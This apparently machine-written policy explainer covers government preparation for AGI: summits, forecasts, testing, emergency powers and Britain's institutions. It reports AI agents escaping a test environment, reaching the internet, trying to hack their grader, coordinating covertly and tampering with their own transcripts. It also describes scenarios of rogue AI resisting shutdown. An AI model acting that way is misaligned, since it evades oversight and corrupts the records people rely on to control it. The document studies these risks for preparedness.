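# Preparing governments for artificial general intelligence: what AI summits can and cannot achieve

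## What are AI summits, and what is the AGI that governments might prepare for?

AI summits are international meetings on advanced artificial intelligence that national governments have hosted since November 2023. Britain, South Korea, France and India have each held one, and Switzerland will hold the fifth in Geneva in June 2027. Ministers and heads of government attend, along with researchers, civil society groups and the chief executives of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, wrote that the series was originally meant to coordinate government action against threats from advanced AI.

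Much of the worry and hope about AI concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. There is no agreed test for it, and serious forecasts of its arrival range from next year to the second half of the century.

### Who calls a summit, and what comes out of it

Each summit happens because one government decides to hold it, and that government largely sets the agenda. The British prime minister called the first to consider the risks of AI, "especially at the frontier of development", according to Loughborough University's *AI Safety Summit 2023*. Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* page. France replaced "Safety" in the title with "Action" for the third, held on 10–11 February 2025 according to the encyclopedia article *AI Safety Summit*, and India later chose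 "Impact".

| Official name | Place | Date | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Park, England | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom |
| AI Seoul Summit | Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom |
| AI Action Summit | Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France |
| AI Impact Summit | New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 (scheduled dates) | India |
| Geneva AI Summit | Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Switzerland |

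The Swiss preparations show how much the host decides. The Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, announced that it wanted to host in *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). Officials told ThePrint that they had picked the name "Geneva AI Summit" to suggest inclusivity and neutrality. The government also chose the theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to help shape the programme, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates will host next, in 2028.

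A summit usually ends with a declaration, a text in which governments state their intentions. Endorsing a declaration, unlike ratifying a treaty, creates no duties under international law. In the Seoul Declaration, for example, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union "affirm our common dedication" to international cooperation and "recognize" various goals, according to the text reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Such texts can still be useful as a shared reference, as Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, argued in November 2026 about a proposed UN framework on AI risk. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", Gill said in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), but countries could use it to build up their own safety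 institutions.

Summits also produce voluntary commitments, which are public promises by companies or governments that are not legally binding. A company that later drops one may lose some reputation. At New Delhi, the Indian government announced a set of these commitments on frontier AI. Perrigo reported that they covered sharing data on how people use AI and improving its performance in under-represented languages.

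### Why governments cannot wait for AGI to be declared

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change as newer ones overtake them. "Superintelligence" means AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. AGI falls somewhere between the two, but people disagree about where.

OpenAI's mission statement defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This definition doesn't specify which humans, at which tasks or by what measure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI "not a super useful term". Both statements appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), an account of a September 2025 roundtable at the US Capitol with about 80 participants.

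*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a far stricter definition so that forecasts can be scored. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The institute counts AGI as having arrived only when more than half of its panel also agrees that it exists.

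The same system can count as AGI under one definition and not the other. Suppose a company builds a system that is smarter than nearly everyone but keeps it for internal use. It could be AGI under OpenAI's wording but not under the institute's, because nobody can buy it. The same is true of a system that costs six times as much as a human expert, although a military or an intelligence agency might gladly pay that much. One speaker at the Capitol roundtable offered a third definition, a system able to "automate the process of automation" by greatly speeding up AI research. Such a system might be poor at many other professions and still change the world faster than one that met the institute's standard.

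If a government waits for an announcement that AGI has arrived, a laboratory, a panel of experts and its own advisers might disagree by years about the date. Participants at the roundtable preferred to watch for capability thresholds, which are levels of ability meant to trigger extra safeguards or government action. The Federation of American Scientists suggests several, including the ability to automate research and the ability to work alone for long periods. Participants expected such abilities to emerge unevenly, which is another reason to track them separately.

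Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, is sceptical of claims about sudden transformation. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, because how well AI does in real use depends on much besides raw capability. He allows for one possible exception, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, with little or no human involvement. Forecasters are more divided over this possibility than any other.

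### When might it come?

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Altman said the world might be "only a couple of years away from early forms of superintelligence". Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said AGI could arrive within five years. A year earlier, according to Perrigo, he had said five to ten years.

Outside the companies, the typical estimate was much later. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

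Part of the gap comes from the institute's demanding definition, and part may come from incentives. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* noted that critics have sometimes dismissed the laboratory heads' warnings as marketing. But the panel has a weakness too, because AI has already caught up with one of its shorter-term forecasts. The institute asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median answers ranged from 3 to 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This suggests that the panel was slow to see how fast AI was improving at software, but software is a narrow part of intellectual work, so the result hardly refutes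 a median of 2050 for every desk job.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) predicted in November that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. Patel bases his argument on progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI research needs those talents less than mathematics does, because laboratories want any method that improves training, and a machine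 that can work tirelessly on well-defined problems is well suited to finding one.

METR found some direct evidence for this. It spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress there on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, probably mostly because the company used AI heavily in research. Doubling the speed of well-scoped tasks is still far from doing research without humans.

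Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the evidence falls short at this point. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50%. They disagree about what happens when computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed. If better AI can keep finding much more efficient ways to use the same resources, each generation speeds up the next and a decade of progress might take six months. Erdil doubts that this feedback loop would run that far.

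Some estimates fall outside even this range. The safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year if nothing slows development, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026). The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein says there is no risk that superintelligence is coming and worries instead about the people who control the technology, Common Dreams reported.

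AGI forecasts also change a lot. Among the forecasters in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), only one moved the date closer during 2025, but everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 did. A ministry that tied its plans to the latest consensus would have had to reverse them within months.

Governments need not wait for experts to agree before they consider the question. The cautious panel's median estimates were an 80% chance of AGI this century and, if it comes, a 25% chance that it comes by 2039. Multiplying the two gives roughly a one in five chance of AGI by 2039, though combining medians like this is only a rough guide. Erdil, the sceptic in the November debate, gives similar odds of something more drastic before 2029. Governments prepare for floods and epidemics that are less likely than that. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that society needs a plan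 that makes sense on either estimate.

Forecasts matter more when the measures are more drastic. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, while someone who shares Kokotajlo's odds could reasonably want to slow it now. Governments can train officials and test models without settling that dispute. Policy experts call such steps "no-regrets measures", meaning that they are worth taking whether AGI comes soon, late or never. Even these steps take time, as when the Swiss government took two years to hold a two-day meeting after stating its intention to do so.

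### Why leaders paid more attention in 2026

Losing control of AI means that systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Until 2026 most discussion of this risk concerned systems that did not yet exist. In July that year OpenAI disclosed a real case, in which its AI agents used unauthorised communication channels during cybersecurity evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do), according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that the agents broke out of the test environment, reached the internet and got into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code.

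Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took the incident as a warning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) noted that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and had tried to hack the system that graded them. Similar but milder incidents had occurred at Anthropic. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over much of the internet. This is one executive's estimate, and the essay includes no calculation to support it.

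The essay, published on 12 September, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei had thought this made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. Amodei now argued that there was plenty to study and that recursive self-improvement was beginning to leave less time for that research. The plan, which would not halt training, would start with outside evaluators working inside each company. Companies in democracies would then adopt common limits, and finally governments worldwide would try to coordinate.

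Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace. Altman agreed to admit outside evaluators, Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis approved of the direction but said the details needed work. More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed a petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI development. A slowdown might still not follow. The Business Times pointed to competition from Chinese firms, investors who wanted growth, and antitrust law, which might forbid rivals from agreeing to go slower.

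At the UN General Assembly's high-level week that month, 135 political leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, by Gill's count in Global Issues. On 23 September Amodei and Altman asked the Security Council for international safeguards. The responses reported in AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) differed widely. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not ignore the two men "because they are right" and wanted a single set of global standards. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any new global governance structure. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technological cliques and urged countries to promote open-source models.

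## What does preparing for AGI require of a government?

A government ready for AGI could find out what the most capable models can do, spot early signs of where they are heading, and use legal powers over the companies that build them. It could respond to an emergency and keep essential services running during one. It would also have plans for jobs, taxes and income, and ways to act with other states.

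No official standard lists these capacities, but several groups have published schemes that cover some of them. The Federation of American Scientists drew six policy options from its 2025 roundtable at the US Capitol. Most concern national security planning, and none includes a power to halt AI development. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, go much further and want governments to develop ways of slowing AI research done by machines. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Two teams at RAND, a US policy research organisation, have studied what officials would do if an AI system escaped control. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, worry that AGI could make the state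 too powerful, or leave it too weak to govern.

The federation bases its case for acting early on no-regrets measures, which would be useful even if AGI never arrived. Backup controls at a waterworks also protect it from ordinary criminals, and officials who can test an AI model can also tell whether a supplier's product works. Roundtable participants also thought contingency planning would give officials practice with AI risks before a crisis. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) makes a similar case from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where experts prepare for threats without knowing their exact form or date.

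The argument is weaker for more drastic measures. A power to halt AI research, for example, would do little good if AI's capabilities stayed modest, and a future government could misuse it.

### Knowing what models can do

Testing a model takes people who can design the tests, access to the model, and a decision about what happens if it does badly. Access is often the hardest part, because companies use their strongest systems internally before they sell them. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Anthropic published those figures voluntarily, and a ministry that tested only products on sale could not have discovered them.

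Chan and colleagues argue that existing reporting laws either cover internal use of AI poorly or don't specify what companies must measure. They suggest that companies report how much of their research is done by AI, how quickly their algorithms become more efficient, how they decide to give AI systems a larger role, and any incidents involving internal systems. Governments could also place independent auditors inside the leading developers, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants.

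Officials also need the results early enough to act on them. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes that developers report at regular intervals, whenever "effective compute" grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on a prepared list. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so it tracks capability more closely than hardware alone. At the time, OpenAI's framework called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Hastings-Woodhouse would set the threshold for reporting an ability well below the threshold for stopping work, which gives officials time to act before the second is reached. The proposal concerns a state-run project, but a government could apply the same triggers to private companies.

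Even a government with good access to AI models may not know enough about them. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, the first of the RAND studies, that models may behave differently in tests than in use. They add that people can modify open-source models with little oversight.

Test results are also useful only if someone acts on them. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose AI system identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process.

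### Foresight

Foresight means deciding in advance which developments would matter and what the government will do if one occurs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs. They include scheming, in which a system covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to behave well, and manipulation of vulnerable users or human operators.

Governments should also watch whether AI has begun to speed up AI research. If AI did all of a company's research, improving the AI would be like adding researchers, but each further improvement would also be harder to find. Economists compare these two effects with a number called the returns to research effort, or *r*. If *r* is below 1, progress slows. At exactly 1 it keeps a steady pace, and above 1 it speeds up for as long as *r* stays there. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and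 1.9 for three branches of AI research. If *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. If a parliament then took a year to pass a law, AI would advance in that year by as much as it would in about ten years at today's pace.

The estimate is shaky because it relies on limited data and simple models. A shortage of computing power for experiments could also prevent the acceleration. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this mixed, and the companies hold much of the data that could settle the question.

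Companies can also tell governments what they expect to build. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that, under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers estimate when their models might pass the highest risk level they have defined. Authorities can then plan their response before such a model exists.

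### Legal powers

The least intrusive legal power is a right to information, and published proposals differ on how far to compel companies to provide it. The federation suggests secure channels through which developers could report incidents and worrying behaviour without fear of punishment. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider compulsory reports in a standard format, and Somani and colleagues would add protections for employees who disclose risks. Compulsory reporting can still encourage candour. Zhang and colleagues note that, under the EU code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Companies have reason to keep quiet when a report could delay a product, so a duty to report seems safer than trusting them to do so voluntarily.

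Powers to delay or stop work are more contentious. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company might have to meet conditions before continuing, such as reliable monitoring of its automated research. A government might also limit how much capabilities could increase in a given period. It could work with data centre operators to develop ways to pause particular AI research jobs without shutting down the whole site. Certain tests would have to take place on networks with no outside connection.

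Someone must decide when to use such powers. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, either technical staff or senior leaders could start an emergency pause. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would approve or reject the training of new models.

That design assumes that the US government has taken over AGI development and runs it as a single project. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should do this. Participants at the Capitol roundtable were sceptical of such proposals. The wartime Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, relied on secrecy and central control, whereas private companies around the world do most AI research, much of it in the open.

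### Emergency response

The second RAND study, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), describes a crisis exercise run four times, beginning in spring 2025, with players acting as senior US national security officials. In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

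The players struggled to choose a response without knowing who was responsible. They wanted to prevent further moves by China, for example around Taiwan, if it had attacked, but they wanted its help to lock down networks quickly if a rogue AI was responsible, and a government could hardly do both. Some steps made sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. The players also thought that the United States had neither a plan nor the means to find compromised machines and shut them down.

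Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former US officials, and the designers chose the scenario, so the exercises don't show how likely such an attack is. They are better evidence that the government lacks plans, because all four groups looked for a way to shut down selected systems and doubted that it had one.

A plan has to specify who can declare an emergency and on what evidence. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. The essay *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* raises the question of who speaks to the public while false messages are spreading online, which technical plans can easily overlook. The federation suggests a coordination hub, modelled partly on the US National Counterterrorism Center. It would bring together intelligence, planning and policy from different agencies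 and support joint exercises, but it would not direct AI development.

Warnings must also reach governments quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence set up in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to Zhang and colleagues, AI companies have much longer to report. California allows 24 hours when people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. In the RAND scenario, the agents had spread worldwide within about a week, so a five-day wait would have used up most of the time to contain them.

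Investigators may not be able to trust the records they receive. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had assigned roughly 1,200 isolated agents to cybersecurity tests. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Companies therefore need to keep logs that their AI systems cannot alter, and governments need analysts who can read those logs quickly.

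What officials should shut off depends on what has gone wrong. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates accidents from cases in which an AI system deliberately resists control. In an accident, automated systems might compete for electricity or money faster than people can intervene. The remedy is an automatic circuit-breaker, like those that halt trading when a stock market crashes. A system that resists control will adapt to each move against it, so officials need a series of increasingly severe steps that leaders have already authorised. They would first isolate individual systems, and might then shut down networks and deny the AI computing power. As a last resort, they would cut electricity and industrial production, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

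Even after containment, a hostile system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start again when the restrictions ended, so officials would have to remove it before lifting them. Gruetzemacher also allows for situations in which regaining control is impossible. No response plan would help then, so the only defence is to make such situations less likely beforehand.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) provides a checklist for judging a country's emergency capacity, which includes an emergency plan that covers AI, explicit arrangements between agencies, exercises with AI scenarios since 2024, and experience handling real AI incidents.

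### Keeping essential services running

Players in the RAND exercises wanted secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure. They did not know which facilities were most at risk or how best to disconnect them, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. A government could learn some of this by asking each utility which functions it can run by hand, for how long, and which suppliers have remote access to its systems.

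Such work also makes it easier for leaders to use their emergency powers. Cutting electricity to stop a rogue system would endanger people on life support and could break supply chains. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know that food, medicine and power supplies can withstand it. He also considers such preparation politically easier than pausing AI development.

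*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that damaging AI incidents may become persistent as companies build AI agents into complex systems. If so, stronger infrastructure would be useful long before AGI, which makes it one of the clearest no-regrets measures.

Some defences against AI misuse take longer to put in place than others. In cybersecurity, AI can speed up both attack and defence, so defence might keep pace. In biology, AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute the vaccine. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to help fund better medical countermeasures, along with other defences against misuse.

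### Jobs, taxes and income

None of the federation's six options addresses livelihoods. Chan and colleagues mention large labour market effects only briefly, as one of several scenarios for which governments should keep an emergency plan.

Many governments collect much of their revenue from wages, through income tax and social insurance contributions. A sudden loss of office jobs would reduce that revenue just as governments had to pay more in benefits. Company profits might rise, but some would go to companies abroad.

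A finance ministry could start by estimating how much revenue it would lose if, say, a tenth of office wages disappeared. It could also choose a level of unemployment that would trigger extra support, and check whether it could quickly pay people who had never claimed benefits. These steps would also help in an ordinary recession, and they wouldn't commit the ministry to a universal basic income or a tax on AI.

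### Acting with other states

An AI system that spreads across borders will soon move beyond any one government's authority. Gruetzemacher points out that containing it would take either coordination between countries or action that violates other countries' sovereignty. A government could need foreign help even to switch off robots within its own borders. Participants in Smith and colleagues' exercises noted that the United States may have imported many of its robots, so officials would need to work with manufacturers abroad.

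Chan and colleagues recommend that countries share information about incidents and develop norms for reporting early warnings. They also call for research on how one party can verify that another is keeping an agreement. Without verification, a limit on automated AI research would be hard to maintain because each side would fear that the other was cheating. They also propose that countries clarify whether and how they would deter a rival from rapidly expanding such research. This proposal is more delicate, because clear warnings might prevent a miscalculation but might also sound like threats.

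The federation emphasizes allies more, especially those that matter to the supply of AI hardware, and suggests that the United States consult them before major actions that affect that supply. Allies alone would not be enough in the RAND scenario, where the United States might need China's help within days. Officials in both countries would need to know whom to call and have some practice working together.

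### The case against heavy preparation

Officials who work on AGI have less time for epidemics, wars and the harm that AI already does, and a small country may have only a handful of people who can test a model. According to the federation, some sceptics consider AGI too distant or too incoherent an idea to deserve sustained attention from policymakers now. Forecasts also change too much to justify large spending that assumes AGI will arrive by a particular date.

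Premature rules are another danger, because governments find it hard to drop rules that no longer make sense. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the order never required companies to run specific tests or report particular abilities. Developers have also learned to improve models by using more computing power when the models answer questions, as Bullock and colleagues describe, and a training threshold does not count this extra computing.

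Experts are still unsure which legal measures work, which is why *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 American specialists. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, concludes that because AI risks are uncertain, governments should concentrate on informing policymakers and responding quickly.

The most serious objection concerns state power. Bullock and colleagues borrow an idea from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who describe free societies as living in a "narrow corridor" between a state too strong for its citizens to restrain and one too weak to govern. AGI could push a country either way. It could give officials far better surveillance and replace the civil servants who now use their own judgement, including those who might refuse an abusive order. If private groups gained these abilities while the state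 did not, people might stop regarding it as legitimate. A government can endanger liberty by preparing too little as well as too much.

Emergency powers carry similar risks. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one, and some RAND players worried about the effect of widespread shutdown switches on civil rights. To limit abuse, Chan and colleagues suggest publishing key information about how government AI systems should behave. They also want citizens to have AI tools that help them detect and challenge unlawful uses.

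These are strong objections to permanent powers to stop AI work, but much weaker objections to expert staff, exercises and backup systems. A cautious government could build knowledge and resilience first, and give any stronger powers narrow triggers, court review and an expiry date. Drafting those powers without passing them might not be enough, because parliament might have no time to pass them if progress accelerated as Chan and colleagues fear. A government that wants the powers available in time therefore has to pass them in advance and accept some risk of abuse.

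### How much does waiting cost?

For example, a testing centre that takes three years to build would be ready at the end of 2029 if work began at the end of 2026, but not until mid-2030 if the government waited until just after the June 2027 summit.

The Forecasting Research Institute's median answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2039. According to Patel, Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 50% chance that AI will be better than any human expert before 2029. The calculation uses exactly 50% and assumes that the technology has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already.

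Under the institute's forecast, the chance that AGI has not yet arrived falls to 80% over 13 years, so after *t* years it is 0.8^(*t*/13). Under Kokotajlo's, it halves every two years, so it is 0.5^(*t*/2). The chance that the centre is ready in time is the value at *t* = 3 if work starts immediately, or at *t* = 3.5 if it starts after the summit. The table also covers a rough version of the centre that takes only one year to build.

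| Measure and forecast | Begun at the end of 2026 | Begun in mid-2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Three years to build, institute's forecast | 95.0% | 94.2% |
| Three years to build, Kokotajlo's forecast | 35% | 30% |
| One year to build, institute's forecast | 98.3% | 97.5% |
| One year to build, Kokotajlo's forecast | 71% | 59% |

On the institute's forecast, waiting for the summit lowers the chance of being ready by less than one percentage point for either version of the centre. On Kokotajlo's, it lowers the chance by five to six points for the full three-year version and by more than ten for the one-year version. The full version will probably be late on Kokotajlo's forecast even if work starts at once. Building faster helps more than starting six months earlier in that case, because the one-year version doubles the chance of being ready. A government that does not know which forecast to believe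 could begin with a small team and basic tests, then expand.

The figures are rough, and the two forecasts describe different events. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, which would make every figure based on his forecast worse. His AGI date has also moved both earlier and later since the start of 2025, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026*. The institute's panel may see less risk in the next few years than an even spread over time implies, and then waiting would do even less harm.

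A government has most reason to wait on measures that need other countries' agreement, but it can start work on most of the seven capacities without that agreement.

| Capacity | Can a state build it alone? | What it needs from companies | What it needs from other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing what models can do | Partly: staff and tests of public models | Access to unreleased models and internal data | Help with access when developers are abroad |
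| Foresight | Mostly: scenarios, warning signs and exercises | Data on how much research AI does | Shared early warnings |
| Legal powers | Partly: laws that bind companies at home | Technical means of pausing work | Cooperation over companies and data centres abroad |
| Emergency response | Partly: a plan, a decision-maker and regular practice | Fast incident reports and help with shutdowns | Containment across borders |
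| Resilience of essential services | Mostly: backups and medical supplies | Work by private utilities and their suppliers | Help with shared power grids and supply chains |
| Jobs, taxes and income | Mostly: benefits, budgets and domestic taxes | Data on hiring and layoffs | Agreement on taxing multinational profits |
| Acting with other states | No: only expert diplomats and its own proposals | Help with verification in data centres | Contacts, joint exercises and agreements |

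## How prepared are governments now?

Britain is better at finding out what advanced AI can do than at coping with an AI emergency. It has expert testers, published scenarios and a prime minister who takes a close interest. But its computer defences are weak, and ministers have refused to give themselves the power to shut down a dangerous AI system. The United States has most of the leading laboratories but relies largely on voluntary promises. China has included AI in its national emergency planning. Most other countries have no company that builds frontier AI and few people who could test it.

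### Testing and foresight in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded around the time of the Bletchley summit, employs over a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). Their work depends on the US government as well as on AI companies. In autumn 2026 the White House stopped American firms from sharing their newest models with Britain, then relented after Narayan lobbied against the ban, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*.

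On 29 November the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI that improves itself. Companies were already using AI to build their next models. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A German summary, HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, reports that they also saw significant limits in current safety tests and no reliable evidence that the tests would work on much more capable systems.

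The institute's measurements support part of this warning. It tracks the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete without help, and that length had been doubling every eight months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, which raised the yearly increase from almost threefold to more than fivefold. The strongest models released since then have improved faster still. But these figures concern hacking, so they are only indirect evidence about whether AI will soon do AI research on its own.

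The warning reached Burnham, who could act on it. He asked the institute to publish the letter on 30 November, the day he announced a new Cabinet committee on AI.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, sets out five scenarios for 2030 that ministries can use to plan ahead. The office, which advises ministers on science, worked with AISI and outside experts.

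| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of intellectual tasks | Limited use, job losses in some sectors, and harms that security measures mostly contain |
| Open Frontier | Outperforms people at a minority of intellectual tasks | Wide use, modest growth, considerable job losses, and harms that are hard to contain |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most intellectual tasks | An economic boom, many new kinds of work, and people still involved in most tasks |
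| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most intellectual tasks | Widespread job losses, with most of the profits going abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all intellectual tasks | Strong growth, widespread job losses, and severe risks from systems that do not act as intended |

In the last three scenarios, something close to AGI exists by 2030. The office chose the scenarios for their variety and gives no likelihoods, so this doesn't mean it puts the chance at three in five. For the original set, drafted in 2023, it took five major uncertainties and imagined two extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Staff removed the implausible ones, and experts then voted for five of the remaining 13. The 2026 version adds a sixth uncertainty by separating job losses from how widely people use AI.

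The office deliberately left British government action out of the scenarios so that departments could check how a policy would fare in each one. The treasury could test its revenue forecasts against the Transformation Economy scenario, for example. But the document is "not a statement of policy", and no department has to change a plan that fails the test. The scenarios would be more useful if ministers also agreed which signs would lead them to act, and what they would do.

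The Tony Blair Institute wants the government to build AI simulations that test policies before ministers commit to them, according to The National's *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair* (2026). Blair warns that governments could fall behind by focusing only on AI's dangers. Simulations might well improve decisions about hospitals or transport, where past data is plentiful. They would be much less reliable for a world like Take-Off, which has no precedent.

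### Who is in charge?

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and reorganised the government's work on AI. On 20 July he gave Narayan a seat in Cabinet and broke up the science department, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026). Four days later Lord Vallance, the former science minister, became chair of an AI Taskforce that reports to Burnham and oversees AISI. Burnham will chair the new Cabinet committee.

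Senior ministers can settle disputes between departments and find money. The November Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). This added to £200 million from the previous spending review. But the reorganisation abolished the department responsible for the government's main cyber security bill while Parliament was still considering it, and the culture department had to take over the bill, as Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes.

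Narayan has compared the government's task with factory inspection. Early laws to protect children in British mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so in 1833 it appointed inspectors, at first only four for thousands of mills. By that comparison, AISI has plenty of inspectors but weak powers, because it is not a regulator. Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments to the cyber bill that would give AISI legal powers.

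The November announcement also left out who would declare an AI emergency and on what evidence. A committee chaired by the prime minister could settle both questions at its first meeting.

### Emergencies and essential services

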